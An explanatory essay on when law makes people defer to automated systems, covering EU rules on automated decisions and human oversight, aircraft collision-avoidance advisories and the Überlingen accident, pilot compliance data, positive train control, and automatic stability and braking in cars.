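# When Law Should Require Deferring to Automated Systems over Human Judgment

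## What it means for law to put a machine's decision above a person's

A deference rule is a legal rule that gives an automated system's output or action priority over a person's judgment. For example, suppose a train is running toward a red signal. The driver knows the line and thinks there is plenty of room to stop, but the onboard protection equipment calculates from the train's speed and the distance left that there isn't, and applies the brakes. There is no time to find out which is right. Many countries' railway rules decide in advance that the equipment takes priority, so the driver may not release the brakes and carry on.

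Laws that require people to defer to machines are unusual. Lawmakers who worry about automated decisions mostly require a person to watch the machine and be able to stop it. Deference rules developed separately in fields that have little else in common, including aviation, railways, nuclear power, public administration and elections. The legal scholar Orly Lobel has proposed extending the idea by making automation mandatory wherever machines clearly do better than people.

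### The basic terms

An equipment mandate requires a system to be installed, but it may or may not settle which prevails when the system's decision conflicts with a person's. For example, a law requiring automatic emergency braking in every new car can still let the driver cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator. The law becomes a deference rule only if it prevents the driver from doing so.

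Control authority is the legal and practical power to decide what happens when person and machine disagree. A person can have the legal power without the practical power, or the reverse, and people who appear to supervise a system sometimes have neither. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives the example of Ofqual, an exams regulator in the UK. In 2020 Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

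A person overrides an automated system by stopping, reversing or replacing its decision, as when a driver cancels automatic braking. Some rules allow only a one-way override. For instance, a probation officer might be free to raise a computer's risk score after reading the file, but not to lower it.

Machines make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to act when action was needed, as when a car does not brake for a pedestrian. A false alarm is action when none was needed, as when a car brakes hard for a shadow. Designers can usually reduce misses by making a system more sensitive, but this causes more false alarms. A deference rule makes those false alarms more harmful, because a person who may ignore one loses a second or two, while a person who has to obey it may end up stopped in fast traffic.

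Automation bias is the human tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. They deferred although no law required it, which complicates any comparison between having deference rules and not having them.

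### The forms a deference rule can take

In the simplest form, the law requires a person to carry out a machine's instruction. A pilot, for example, must follow a collision alarm even if an air traffic controller has just told the crew to do the opposite. But the pilot still flies the aircraft, and one who is convinced the alarm is wrong can refuse and answer for it later. This kind of rule therefore depends on training and discipline to work.

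Where the machine acts by itself, as with the train's brakes, the driver no longer chooses whether to obey. The driver's judgment still matters beforehand, in driving so that the system never has to step in, and afterwards, when someone must decide whether it is safe to move off. But a driver who rightly objects to the braking cannot stop it in the few seconds when doing so might help.

Some rules go further and forbid people to interrupt the machine or do its task by hand. Nuclear regulators, for example, want certain protective actions to run to the end once begun, so that operators can't cut them short because the readings have started to look better. The train driver may be able to release the brakes once the danger has passed, but the reactor operator either has no such control or is forbidden to use it until the sequence is over.

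In public administration, the law can bind an official to a score, for example by requiring the official to refuse an application when the applicant's points fall below a threshold. Such a system still leaves room for judgment, because somebody has to decide what goes into the score, such as whether a job counts as skilled work or whether a missed appointment counts as a refusal to cooperate. An official who cannot change the result can therefore still influence the inputs. This may allow a fair result in a hard case, but it may also bring back the inconsistency that the score was supposed to remove.

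Finally, the law may require a court or an election office to treat a computer's record as correct. Unlike the other forms, which govern people's actions, this one governs what they must believe. A judge presumes that a computer's log is accurate unless the other side produces evidence of a fault. Election officials certify the machine's count unless the law provides for a recount. The presumption formally leaves the judge a great deal of discretion to reject the record, but in practice much depends on whether the person disputing it can obtain the software and error reports that would cast doubt on it.

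For that reason, the forms of deference can't be ranked neatly from weak to strong. A presumption that a defendant has no means of rebutting can be more binding than an order that a pilot is physically able to disobey. A deference rule's label is less informative than whether somebody has a chance to refuse and would have the information to refuse sensibly.

### The opposite default in European law

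The European Union has written the opposite principle into law twice, as a right for people affected by decisions and as a duty on companies that build AI systems.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions. A fully automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation making the decision, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.

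The required safeguards depend on which exception applies. For contracts and consent, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision, according to the text reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide its own suitable safeguards instead. Article 22 therefore allows a parliament to pass a statute letting a computer settle tax bills with no official involved, provided the statute's safeguards are good enough. Sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, may be used in an automated decision only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and again with safeguards.

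So Article 22 leaves room for deference rules, but it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2017 the police in Durham, in the north of England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, and the organisation should treat it that way. The regulator offers this as practical advice, not legal interpretation. But the advice does identify a weakness in Article 22, since a decision may fall outside the article because a person was involved, even if that person always agrees with the machine and contributes nothing.

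The wording of Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it to start from the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of from a right not to face them. The proposal would also have let firms rely on the contract exception even where a person could take the decision. A draft by the Council of the EU (2026), where the member states' governments negotiate, restored the wording of a right. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that the governments had agreed their position on the wider package and that talks could start once the European Parliament had settled its own. The existing article remains in force until those talks produce a law.

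The duty on companies is in Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It requires human oversight, meaning that a person must be able to monitor, question and stop an automated system. It covers only "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products regulated by the laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, which include education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

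Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the risks from misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. How much oversight is enough depends on the danger, on the system's autonomy and on the setting. The provider may build the measures into the product or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

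- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

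Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone. The obligations for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to the product-related systems of Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Lawmakers postponed the obligations partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines for those standards and only one standard published so far, on quality management.

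The same amendment narrowed Article 14's reach. It moved machinery to a part of Annex I where, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Act's full high-risk regime does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. Trains and motor vehicles were in that part of the annex from the start, so Article 14 does not apply directly to some of the machines whose decisions other laws already place above the driver's.

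Even where it applies, Article 14 sets out what providers must make possible but not when an overseer should step in. Its wording also does not clearly stop another law from penalising someone who presses the stop button without good reason. A court might read the power to "disregard, override or reverse" more generously, as a freedom the overseer must have in practice, but the question is untested.

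Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the Act's legislative history does not explain the choice. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the reluctance to accept a machine's output even when it is right, which is the error a deference rule exists to prevent. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that the awareness duty will do much to reduce automation bias. The duty falls on the provider, but the bias arises in the deployer's offices, and proving that it distorted a decision would often require knowing what the unbiased decision would have been.

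### Four questions to ask of any deference rule

The case for requiring deference to a machine depends on how often the machine is right when it and the person disagree, which a high overall accuracy figure does not show. Suppose a system and its operator agree in 9,900 cases out of 10,000. A deference rule affects only the other 100. If the machine is right in 80 of them and the person in 20, an operator who must obey makes 20 errors, while one who always overrides the machine makes 80. If the split is reversed, obeying produces 80 errors and overriding produces 20, even though the machine's overall accuracy is only 0.6 percentage points lower. The errors must also be weighted by severity, since one failure to stop before a collision can do more harm than a great many needless stops. The answer also depends on the comparator, the human performance against which the machine is judged, because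 a system that outperforms the average driver may still do worse than a careful and competent one.

Rules that put a machine's decision above a person's differ in what override they leave. A rule may allow no override, a one-way override, or an override only when the equipment is visibly broken. It may also allow an override that nobody has time to use. The EDPS points out that human judgment helps in self-driving cars only if the operator has enough time to react and an interface that supports it.

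The person who obeyed a faulty instruction may face a liability claim, as may the person who overrode a sound one, the manufacturer, or the authority that wrote the rule. This risk affects behaviour before any accident happens. The EDPS notes that operators may leave a doubtful output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding a machine that later proves right. If the law punishes mistaken overrides but excuses mistaken obedience, it can create something close to a duty to defer without enacting one.

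A driver's misjudgment usually affects only one train, but a software fault can cause a common-mode failure, in which many copies of a system fail in the same way. A rule that forbids people to intervene then multiplies the damage. The people who have to take over may also be out of practice, because a deference rule that works well for years can leave behind staff who have rarely had to do the job themselves. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a warning from the European Parliament, issued before the Act passed, that relying on AI deprives people of opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills.

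## Collision alarms that outrank air traffic controllers

Pilots under air traffic control normally have to fly the heading and altitude that the controller gives them. But when the aircraft's collision avoidance system issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb, descend or change vertical speed, the RA takes priority over the controller's instructions. Aviation authorities stated the crew's duty to follow an RA firmly only after two aircraft collided over southern Germany in 2002 because one crew followed the controller's instruction while the other followed its RA.

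The machine is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, and airliners carry a version called TCAS II. The equipment mandate came well before a clear deference rule. In 1986 an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people, and the US Congress responded by requiring TCAS II on some categories of aircraft. By the early 2000s the requirement was worldwide, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European organisation for air traffic safety. (ACAS is the name of the international standard, and TCAS II is the most common equipment built to it.)

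### How TCAS works

About once a second, TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply, and most replies also give altitude. TCAS has no information about the controller's instructions or the pilots' intentions. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder or issue an RA against one that does not report its altitude.

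TCAS then estimates how long the two aircraft have until they are closest to each other. An American scientist, John Morrel, proposed the method in 1956:

time to closest approach = distance between the aircraft ÷ speed at which that distance is shrinking

TCAS uses both the time until two aircraft would collide and the distance between them to decide when to issue an alert. It uses time because the same distance can leave pilots with very different amounts of time to react. Two airliners 10 nautical miles apart have 40 seconds left if they are closing at 900 knots, and two minutes if they are closing at 300 knots. TCAS also uses a minimum distance because two aircraft drifting slowly together can be very close while the calculated time to collision is still long. For the early warning, this minimum ranges from 0.3 to 1.3 nautical miles, according to slides by the US aviation regulator, the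 FAA. TCAS runs a similar test on altitude, and issues no alert if the aircraft will pass far enough apart vertically.

The early warning, a traffic advisory, typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach. The crew should then look for the other aircraft and get ready, but not manoeuvre. The resolution advisory (RA) typically follows 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach, with the longer times at higher altitudes. The collision avoidance system (TCAS) compares climbing with descending. If both would give enough vertical distance, it selects the one that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude. It repeats the assessment every second, and may strengthen, weaken or reverse the RA.

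When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two systems must avoid choosing the same direction. Usually one detects the threat slightly earlier, chooses a direction, say up, and transmits a message that restricts the other aircraft to downward RAs. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its choice and the other reverses. EUROCONTROL notes that the usual term, "coordination", may mislead, because the systems only transmit their choices and do not negotiate.

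The pilots hear a spoken command and see on their instruments which vertical speeds to avoid. They should start the manoeuvre within five seconds, or within two and a half seconds if TCAS strengthens or reverses an earlier RA.

### Why a contrary manoeuvre is worse than none

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same altitude, and each has time to climb or descend 300 feet. If both crews follow their RAs, they pass 600 feet apart. If one crew follows its RA and the other does nothing, they pass 300 feet apart. If the other crew instead moves 300 feet the wrong way, the aircraft collide, partly because the first crew obeyed.

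Law (2002) described a similar real encounter in EUROCONTROL's safety publication *ACAS Bulletin*. An ATR 72 and a Boeing 737 were approaching head-on at about 7,000 feet. The controller, busy with another conflict, was late in telling the 737 to descend. TCAS then issued a "climb" RA to the 737 and a "descend" RA to the ATR. The 737's pilot kept descending, as the controller had ordered. TCAS then issued an RA for the ATR to descend faster, which took it towards a third aircraft below. The ATR and the 737 were at the same height when they crossed, less than a nautical mile apart. According to Law, the vertical gap would have been 600 feet if the 737 had climbed.

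EUROCONTROL warns that a crew that doesn't respond to an RA may also leave the other aircraft with less protection than if the unresponsive aircraft had no TCAS. This is because, once the two systems have coordinated, each has ruled out one direction on the assumption that the other aircraft will go that way. Whether it is safe to obey an RA therefore depends partly on what the other crew does, and there is no time to ask. A pilot who insists on judging each RA individually makes it less safe for other pilots to obey theirs.

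This explains why both crews should follow the same source of instructions, but not why that source should be TCAS, since a controller could in principle coordinate them too. Law's answer was that TCAS has better information about the last few seconds. A controller's radar display updated every 4 to 10 seconds, showed altitude in steps of 100 feet, and could lag a manoeuvring aircraft by as much as 500 feet. TCAS updated every second, in steps of 25 feet for aircraft with suitable transponders. A controller also has to notice the problem, work out a solution and explain it over a radio channel that may be busy. Controllers do know about traffic further away and what each aircraft is about to do, but that knowledge is most useful minutes ahead, before TCAS issues an alert.

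Law also described an encounter in which both crews obeyed their collision alarms, one of them against a controller's instruction, and passed 1,020 feet apart vertically. He chose his seven cases to teach a lesson, so they show how disobeying an alarm can go wrong but not how often it does.

### The near-collision over Japan and the Überlingen accident

On 31 January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, nearly collided over Japan. A controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but used the 747's call sign, so the 747 began to descend instead. TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's crew descended as instructed, but the 747's captain, who could see the other aircraft, also kept descending. He avoided a collision with a violent manoeuvre at the last moment, which injured about 100 people on board.

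One of Law's cases matches this encounter, though it does not name the airline. In it, the reported gap was 10 metres, and the airline's procedures at the time let a manoeuvre based on sight take precedence over an RA. If so, the pilot was following his employer's rules, which gave priority to the kind of judgment that TCAS was meant to back up. Sight is unreliable here because the crew may be watching the wrong aircraft and cannot see what the other crew intends to do.

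EUROCONTROL was preparing Law's bulletin, which urged pilots to follow RAs, when a collision of the kind it was meant to prevent took place. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict warning system. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS issued RAs for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend.

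The Tupolev's crew kept descending, and the controller, who did not know about the RAs, repeated his instruction. The 757's crew also descended, as TCAS had told them to. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. German investigators found that the Tupolev's flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid. They also criticised the wider rules as incomplete and partly contradictory. A Swiss court later convicted four employees of the air traffic control company.

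The 757's crew did what the present rule requires but were still killed. TCAS might have helped by reversing the RAs once both aircraft were clearly descending. However, version 7.0 sometimes failed to do this when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude, according to the reference page *TCAS II version 7.1*. The next version added logic for this situation, which the Flight Safety Foundation calls a "vertical chase". Europe made that version compulsory for larger aircraft from December 2015, more than thirteen years after the accident.

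### How guidance became a duty

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the standards countries then write into their own rules, already had several texts on RAs in 2002. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter to governments dated 30 August, collected them:

- The rules of the air left the pilot responsible for whatever action would "best avert a collision", including manoeuvres based on RAs.
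- Technical guidance warned that pilots must avoid manoeuvring opposite to an RA.
- Air traffic procedures told controllers not to alter an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported an RA manoeuvre.
- Training objectives from 1997 advised that a pilot with conflicting instructions "should follow the RA".

ICAO had already answered the question that the Tupolev's crew faced, but only as a "should" in an attachment about training. The main rule left the decision to the pilot, so a crew reading it could reasonably conclude that TCAS was one source of advice among several.

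The letter asked governments to correct this by having their airlines put RA procedures in operations manuals and train and test crews on them. It also reported that Japanese investigators, whose findings came out eleven days after Überlingen, wanted ICAO to strengthen its own wording. ICAO did so in November 2003. Its flight procedures now require pilots to follow an RA immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They also forbid pilots to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an RA.

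The EU's rules of the air contain the same three commands in nearly the same words. In the US, section 91.123 of the federal aviation rules prohibits a pilot from departing from a controller's clearance without an amended one, except in an emergency or in response to an RA. This protects pilots who obey TCAS but does not require them to obey it. In the terms used earlier, the European text is a full deference rule, while the American one removes a legal obstacle to deferring and leaves the rest to airline procedures and training.

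### Exceptions and the controller's responsibility

A pilot need not follow an RA if doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take priority over it. Part of this ranking is built into the equipment. When a ground-proximity or wind-shear warning sounds, TCAS cancels any active RA and issues no new ones until ten seconds after the warning ends. It also issues no "descend" RAs below about 1,100 feet above the ground, and no RAs at all below about 1,000 feet.

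The exception is narrow. A crew that cannot comply with an RA may stay level, but must not move in the opposite direction to the RA. Law described two 737s that received "climb" RAs while at their maximum certified altitude. One pilot climbed only about 100 feet, which still helped because the conflicting aircraft was descending. The second pilot decided he could not climb and instead descended towards an aircraft that was correctly descending.

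The controller's instructions bind the crew until TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA). Drozdowski (2017), in *ATC vertical rate and heading instructions*, described an Embraer crew who stopped their descent because of a traffic advisory, although there was no risk of losing separation from the aircraft that had triggered it. The controller had set the rate of descent to take the Embraer below a third aircraft, and had to order an extra turn to keep the Embraer and the third aircraft apart.

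Under the EU rules, once a pilot reports a resolution advisory (RA) or departs from a clearance to follow one, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from any others that the manoeuvre directly affects. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging that the aircraft is returning to its clearance or after issuing a new one.

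Responsibility can pass before the controller knows about it. As at Überlingen, a controller may keep giving instructions to a crew who have received an RA but have been too busy to report it. Some countries now send RAs automatically to controllers' screens, but the information can arrive several seconds late, after the RA has changed. EUROCONTROL therefore advises controllers who see two aircraft dangerously close, and have heard no report of an RA, to order turns instead of climbs or descents. TCAS gives only vertical instructions, so a turn does not contradict them.

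### How often pilots comply

In Europe, more than two-thirds of RAs occur while the aircraft still have the separation that air traffic control requires. In a typical case, an aircraft is climbing fast towards an assigned altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft. TCAS has no data on where the climbing aircraft will level off, so it projects the climb forward and predicts a conflict. Pilots and controllers often call these alarms a nuisance. The duty to obey still applies, because the crew cannot reliably tell at the time which alarms are unnecessary. Obeying usually does little harm, since most RAs that require a departure from clearance should move the aircraft by no more than a few hundred feet.

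EUROCONTROL analysed a year of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours, to find out whether pilots comply with resolution advisories (RAs). The first edition of the study, *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2021), reported 1,373 RAs, or one every 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years. In the revised edition, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) counted 1,503 RAs, including changes to earlier ones. They selected the 1,176 initial RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, but could not grade all of them from the radar data.

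They used two methods. The strict method checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. The adjusted method gave the pilot five seconds to react, then checked whether the aircraft's vertical speed was changing as fast as it should.

| Response to the first RA | Strict, 8 seconds | Strict, 12 seconds | Adjusted, 8 seconds | Adjusted, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
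| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | not separated | not separated | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The most alarming figure, 34% flown the opposite way, is probably much too high. Most RAs in the study were instructions to level off, typically issued to aircraft climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet per minute. If a pilot climbing at 2,100 feet per minute reacted after five seconds and then slowed the climb at the standard rate, the aircraft would still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute at the eighth second, and the strict method could count that as opposite. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the method overcounts opposite responses, though they say confirming this would require data recorded on board.

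The results for "climb" and "descend" RAs are harder to explain away. On either method, and at every time checked, no more than about a third of crews followed these RAs correctly. On the adjusted method, nearly a quarter showed no measurable response after eight seconds. More than half of the responses to strengthened or reversed RAs were also wrong, though this is based on only about 30 cases. On the adjusted method, 59% of airline crews followed RAs, compared with 40% of business jet crews.

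Michalski and Drozdowski could not determine whether safety suffered. In close encounters, aircraft whose crews followed a "descend" RA passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically, compared with 60 feet when the crew went the opposite way, but these averages come from only four and two cases, respectively. For RAs to stop climbing, the "opposite" group ended up further apart, perhaps because many of those aircraft were about to level off anyway. To measure the effect properly, researchers would also need to estimate how close each pair would have come without TCAS. The study's summary nevertheless states that compliance improves safety, which is plausible given how TCAS works but is not established by these numbers.

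The study did not examine why crews failed to comply. EUROCONTROL's handbook lists as reasons misinterpreting the display or the spoken command, giving priority to the controller, and trusting one's own eyes or judgment. FlightGlobal reported that the international associations of pilots and controllers called the trend of non-compliance alarming. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss regulator FOCA, shows that the frequency of reported RAs in Switzerland was stable from 2022 to 2024, but it gives no compliance rate. EUROCONTROL still wrote in 2025 that pilots do not always follow RAs.

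### Autopilots that fly the advisory

On most aircraft the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot and fly the RA by hand. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the RA. If the autopilot is on when the RA arrives, it starts the manoeuvre within three to five seconds, depending on how sharply it accelerates, and aims for the required vertical speed with a small margin. Every A350 and A380 has the function, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. By September 2021, about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft were flying with it enabled.

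The pilot can still override the autopilot. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, tells crews to watch the autopilot throughout and take over if it does not hold the commanded speed. The pilot's legal duty is therefore unchanged, but a pilot who freezes now complies by default instead of disobeying, as would happen on other aircraft.

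That difference matters because many of the failures in the radar study look more like slowness or hesitation than defiance. A stricter law or heavier penalties would do little for a surprised pilot who meets an RA once in eight years and has five seconds to react, while automatic execution addresses this problem directly. A duty to obey is more useful against deliberate choices, such as the 747 captain's decision to trust his eyes or the Tupolev crew's decision to trust the controller. It also establishes what airlines should train and when controllers should stop giving instructions, and it is still needed on aircraft without such an autopilot.

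The autopilot will fly a mistaken RA as promptly as a correct one, though with TCAS the harm from this is usually small. Airbus has also tried to prevent unnecessary RAs when aircraft level off near other traffic, using a separate function that slows the climb or descent after a traffic advisory. EUROCONTROL says the autopilot's performance is equal to or better than manual flying "by design", but that claim is based on its specification, not on measurements in service. Michalski and Drozdowski found no clear difference in compliance between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but they did not separate Airbuses with autopilots that could fly an RA from those without.

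## Automatic braking and speed control required in trains and cars

An airline pilot can disconnect an autopilot that is flying a resolution advisory, but an American train driver usually has to wait for the train to stop before releasing brakes applied by positive train control (PTC). PTC stops a train that is about to pass a stop signal or enter a curve too fast. Cars have similar systems, but lawmakers have been much more willing to let motorists switch them off or override them.

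### Positive train control

US law requires PTC to prevent four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, trains entering track where people are working, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. A computer in the locomotive holds a map of the line, including gradients and speed limits. It works out the train's position from satellite signals and wheel sensors, and learns by radio how far the train may go. It then keeps recalculating how much track the train needs in order to stop:

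stopping distance = speed × time for the brakes to take hold + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a freight train is travelling at 80 km/h, its brakes need 10 seconds to take hold, and they then slow it by 0.25 metres per second every second. It needs about 1,210 metres to stop. At 40 km/h it would need only about 360 metres, because the distance it travels after the brakes take hold grows with the square of its speed. On a 1% downhill slope, gravity cancels about two-fifths of the deceleration, and the train travelling at 80 km/h needs about 1,850 metres.

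Repeating this calculation for every speed produces a braking curve, which gives the highest speed at which the train can still stop in time from each point on the line. As the train's speed nears this limit, the computer warns the driver. If the train still reaches the limit, the computer applies the brakes.

The computer can only estimate how quickly a train will slow when it brakes, because that depends on the train's weight, its length and the state of its brakes, so designers add a safety margin. The larger the margin, the more often PTC stops a train whose driver was about to brake in time. A needless stop by a long freight train can block a line for a while, but it rarely hurts anyone, which makes it easier to justify not letting the driver cancel the braking.

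A disaster led Congress to require PTC. On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The commuter train's driver had been sending text messages. Federal accident investigators had recommended such systems for many years, and Congress was already considering a rail safety bill. The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law five weeks after the collision. It required PTC by the end of 2015 on main lines with regular passenger services, and on the largest freight railways' main lines that carry chemicals poisonous to inhale.

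The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, had to write the detailed rules. In 2010 it estimated that PTC would cost about $13.2 billion over 20 years, roughly 20 times its estimated safety benefits of $674 million. The FRA would have struggled to defend such a rule if the statute had not required it. The railways missed the 2015 deadline, and Congress extended it to 2018, with two more years for railways that had made enough progress. PTC could have prevented two derailments in which passenger trains entered curves much too fast, one in Philadelphia in 2015 that killed eight people and one in DuPont, Washington, in 2017 that killed three.

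A rule that puts a machine in charge must also cover what happens when the machine fails. If PTC fails during a journey, the FRA's rules let the train continue under the driver's full control, but at lower speeds that limit the harm from a mistake. The crew must report the failure, and the train proceeds at low or medium speed until dispatchers can keep the track ahead of it clear. After that, on a line with working signals, a passenger train may travel at up to 59 mph and a freight train at up to 49 mph. Without signals, the limit for a passenger train is 30 mph.

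By the end of 2020, PTC was operating on all of the roughly 57,500 route miles the law covers. Its effect on deaths is harder to measure. Federal investigators have counted more than 150 accidents over about half a century that PTC could have prevented, with more than 300 deaths, or around six a year on average. Most of those deaths occurred in a small number of accidents, so a few years with fewer deaths would be weak evidence that PTC had saved lives. The railways also report how often PTC brakes a train as intended, but in some of those cases the driver would have braked a moment later anyway.

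PTC also generally does not stop a train from running into the back of another when both are on track where the rules already require the driver to go slowly and be ready to stop within half the distance visible ahead. In March 2024, a freight train in Pennsylvania hit a stopped train in this way, and a third train then hit the wreckage.

### Electronic stability control

The evidence for electronic stability control (ESC) in cars was much stronger. ESC compares the direction the driver is steering with the car's actual movement. If the car begins to spin, or slides straight ahead in a bend, the computer brakes individual wheels and can cut engine power to bring the car back to the heading the driver wants. The driver still chooses where to go, so ESC has less room to conflict with the driver's judgment than automatic braking does.

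The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) based its electronic stability control (ESC) rule on crash records. Its researchers compared similar cars with and without ESC, and used types of crash that ESC should not affect as a check on other differences between the cars. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) estimated that ESC reduced single-vehicle crashes by 34% for passenger cars and 59% for sport utility vehicles (SUVs). For rollovers in such crashes, the estimates were 71% and 84%. Any other safety improvements in newer cars seem unlikely to explain reductions this large.

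NHTSA expected electronic stability control (ESC) to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. Manufacturers already planned to fit ESC to 71% of new vehicles by the 2011 model year, so the agency attributed only 1,547 to 2,534 of those lives to the rule. ESC cost about $111 per vehicle on top of anti-lock brakes. At a 3% discount rate, the rule cost between $180,000 and $330,000 for each life saved, counting each injury prevented as a fraction of a life saved.

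Congress had told NHTSA to issue a standard against rollovers by April 2009, and the agency finished two years early. Standard 126 has applied to all new light vehicles since September 2011, with an extra year for some vehicles built in stages. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2011) cited an updated crash study and again described the benefits as high.

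In the test, a machine turns the steering wheel one way and then the other while the car coasts at 50 mph. One second after the wheel returns to straight, the car's rotation must have slowed to 35% of its peak rate or less, and after 1.75 seconds to 20% or less. A car that barely responded to the steering would pass this test easily, so the standard also requires the car to move sideways by a minimum distance, six feet for most vehicles.

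Despite the evidence for ESC, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014) lets manufacturers fit an "ESC Off" switch. NHTSA accepted that drivers can have good reasons to use one, for instance when a car is stuck in sand, has snow chains on, or is on a racetrack. A warning light must stay on while ESC is off. Except in some four-wheel-drive settings, ESC must also come back on the next time the driver starts the car, so a driver who turns it off to get out of a snowdrift won't leave it off for months.

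### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) replaces the driver's judgment more directly. It brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not braked, and adds force when the driver has braked too gently. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, that they would fit AEB to nearly all their vehicles. The last of them met its final target this year, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

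Under the voluntary promise, a system could qualify by slowing a car by only 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph. Most deaths, injuries and damage happen in crashes above 25 mph, as NHTSA pointed out when it decided that voluntary action was not enough. In 2021 Congress ordered the agency to require automatic emergency braking, and it issued Standard 127 in May 2024.

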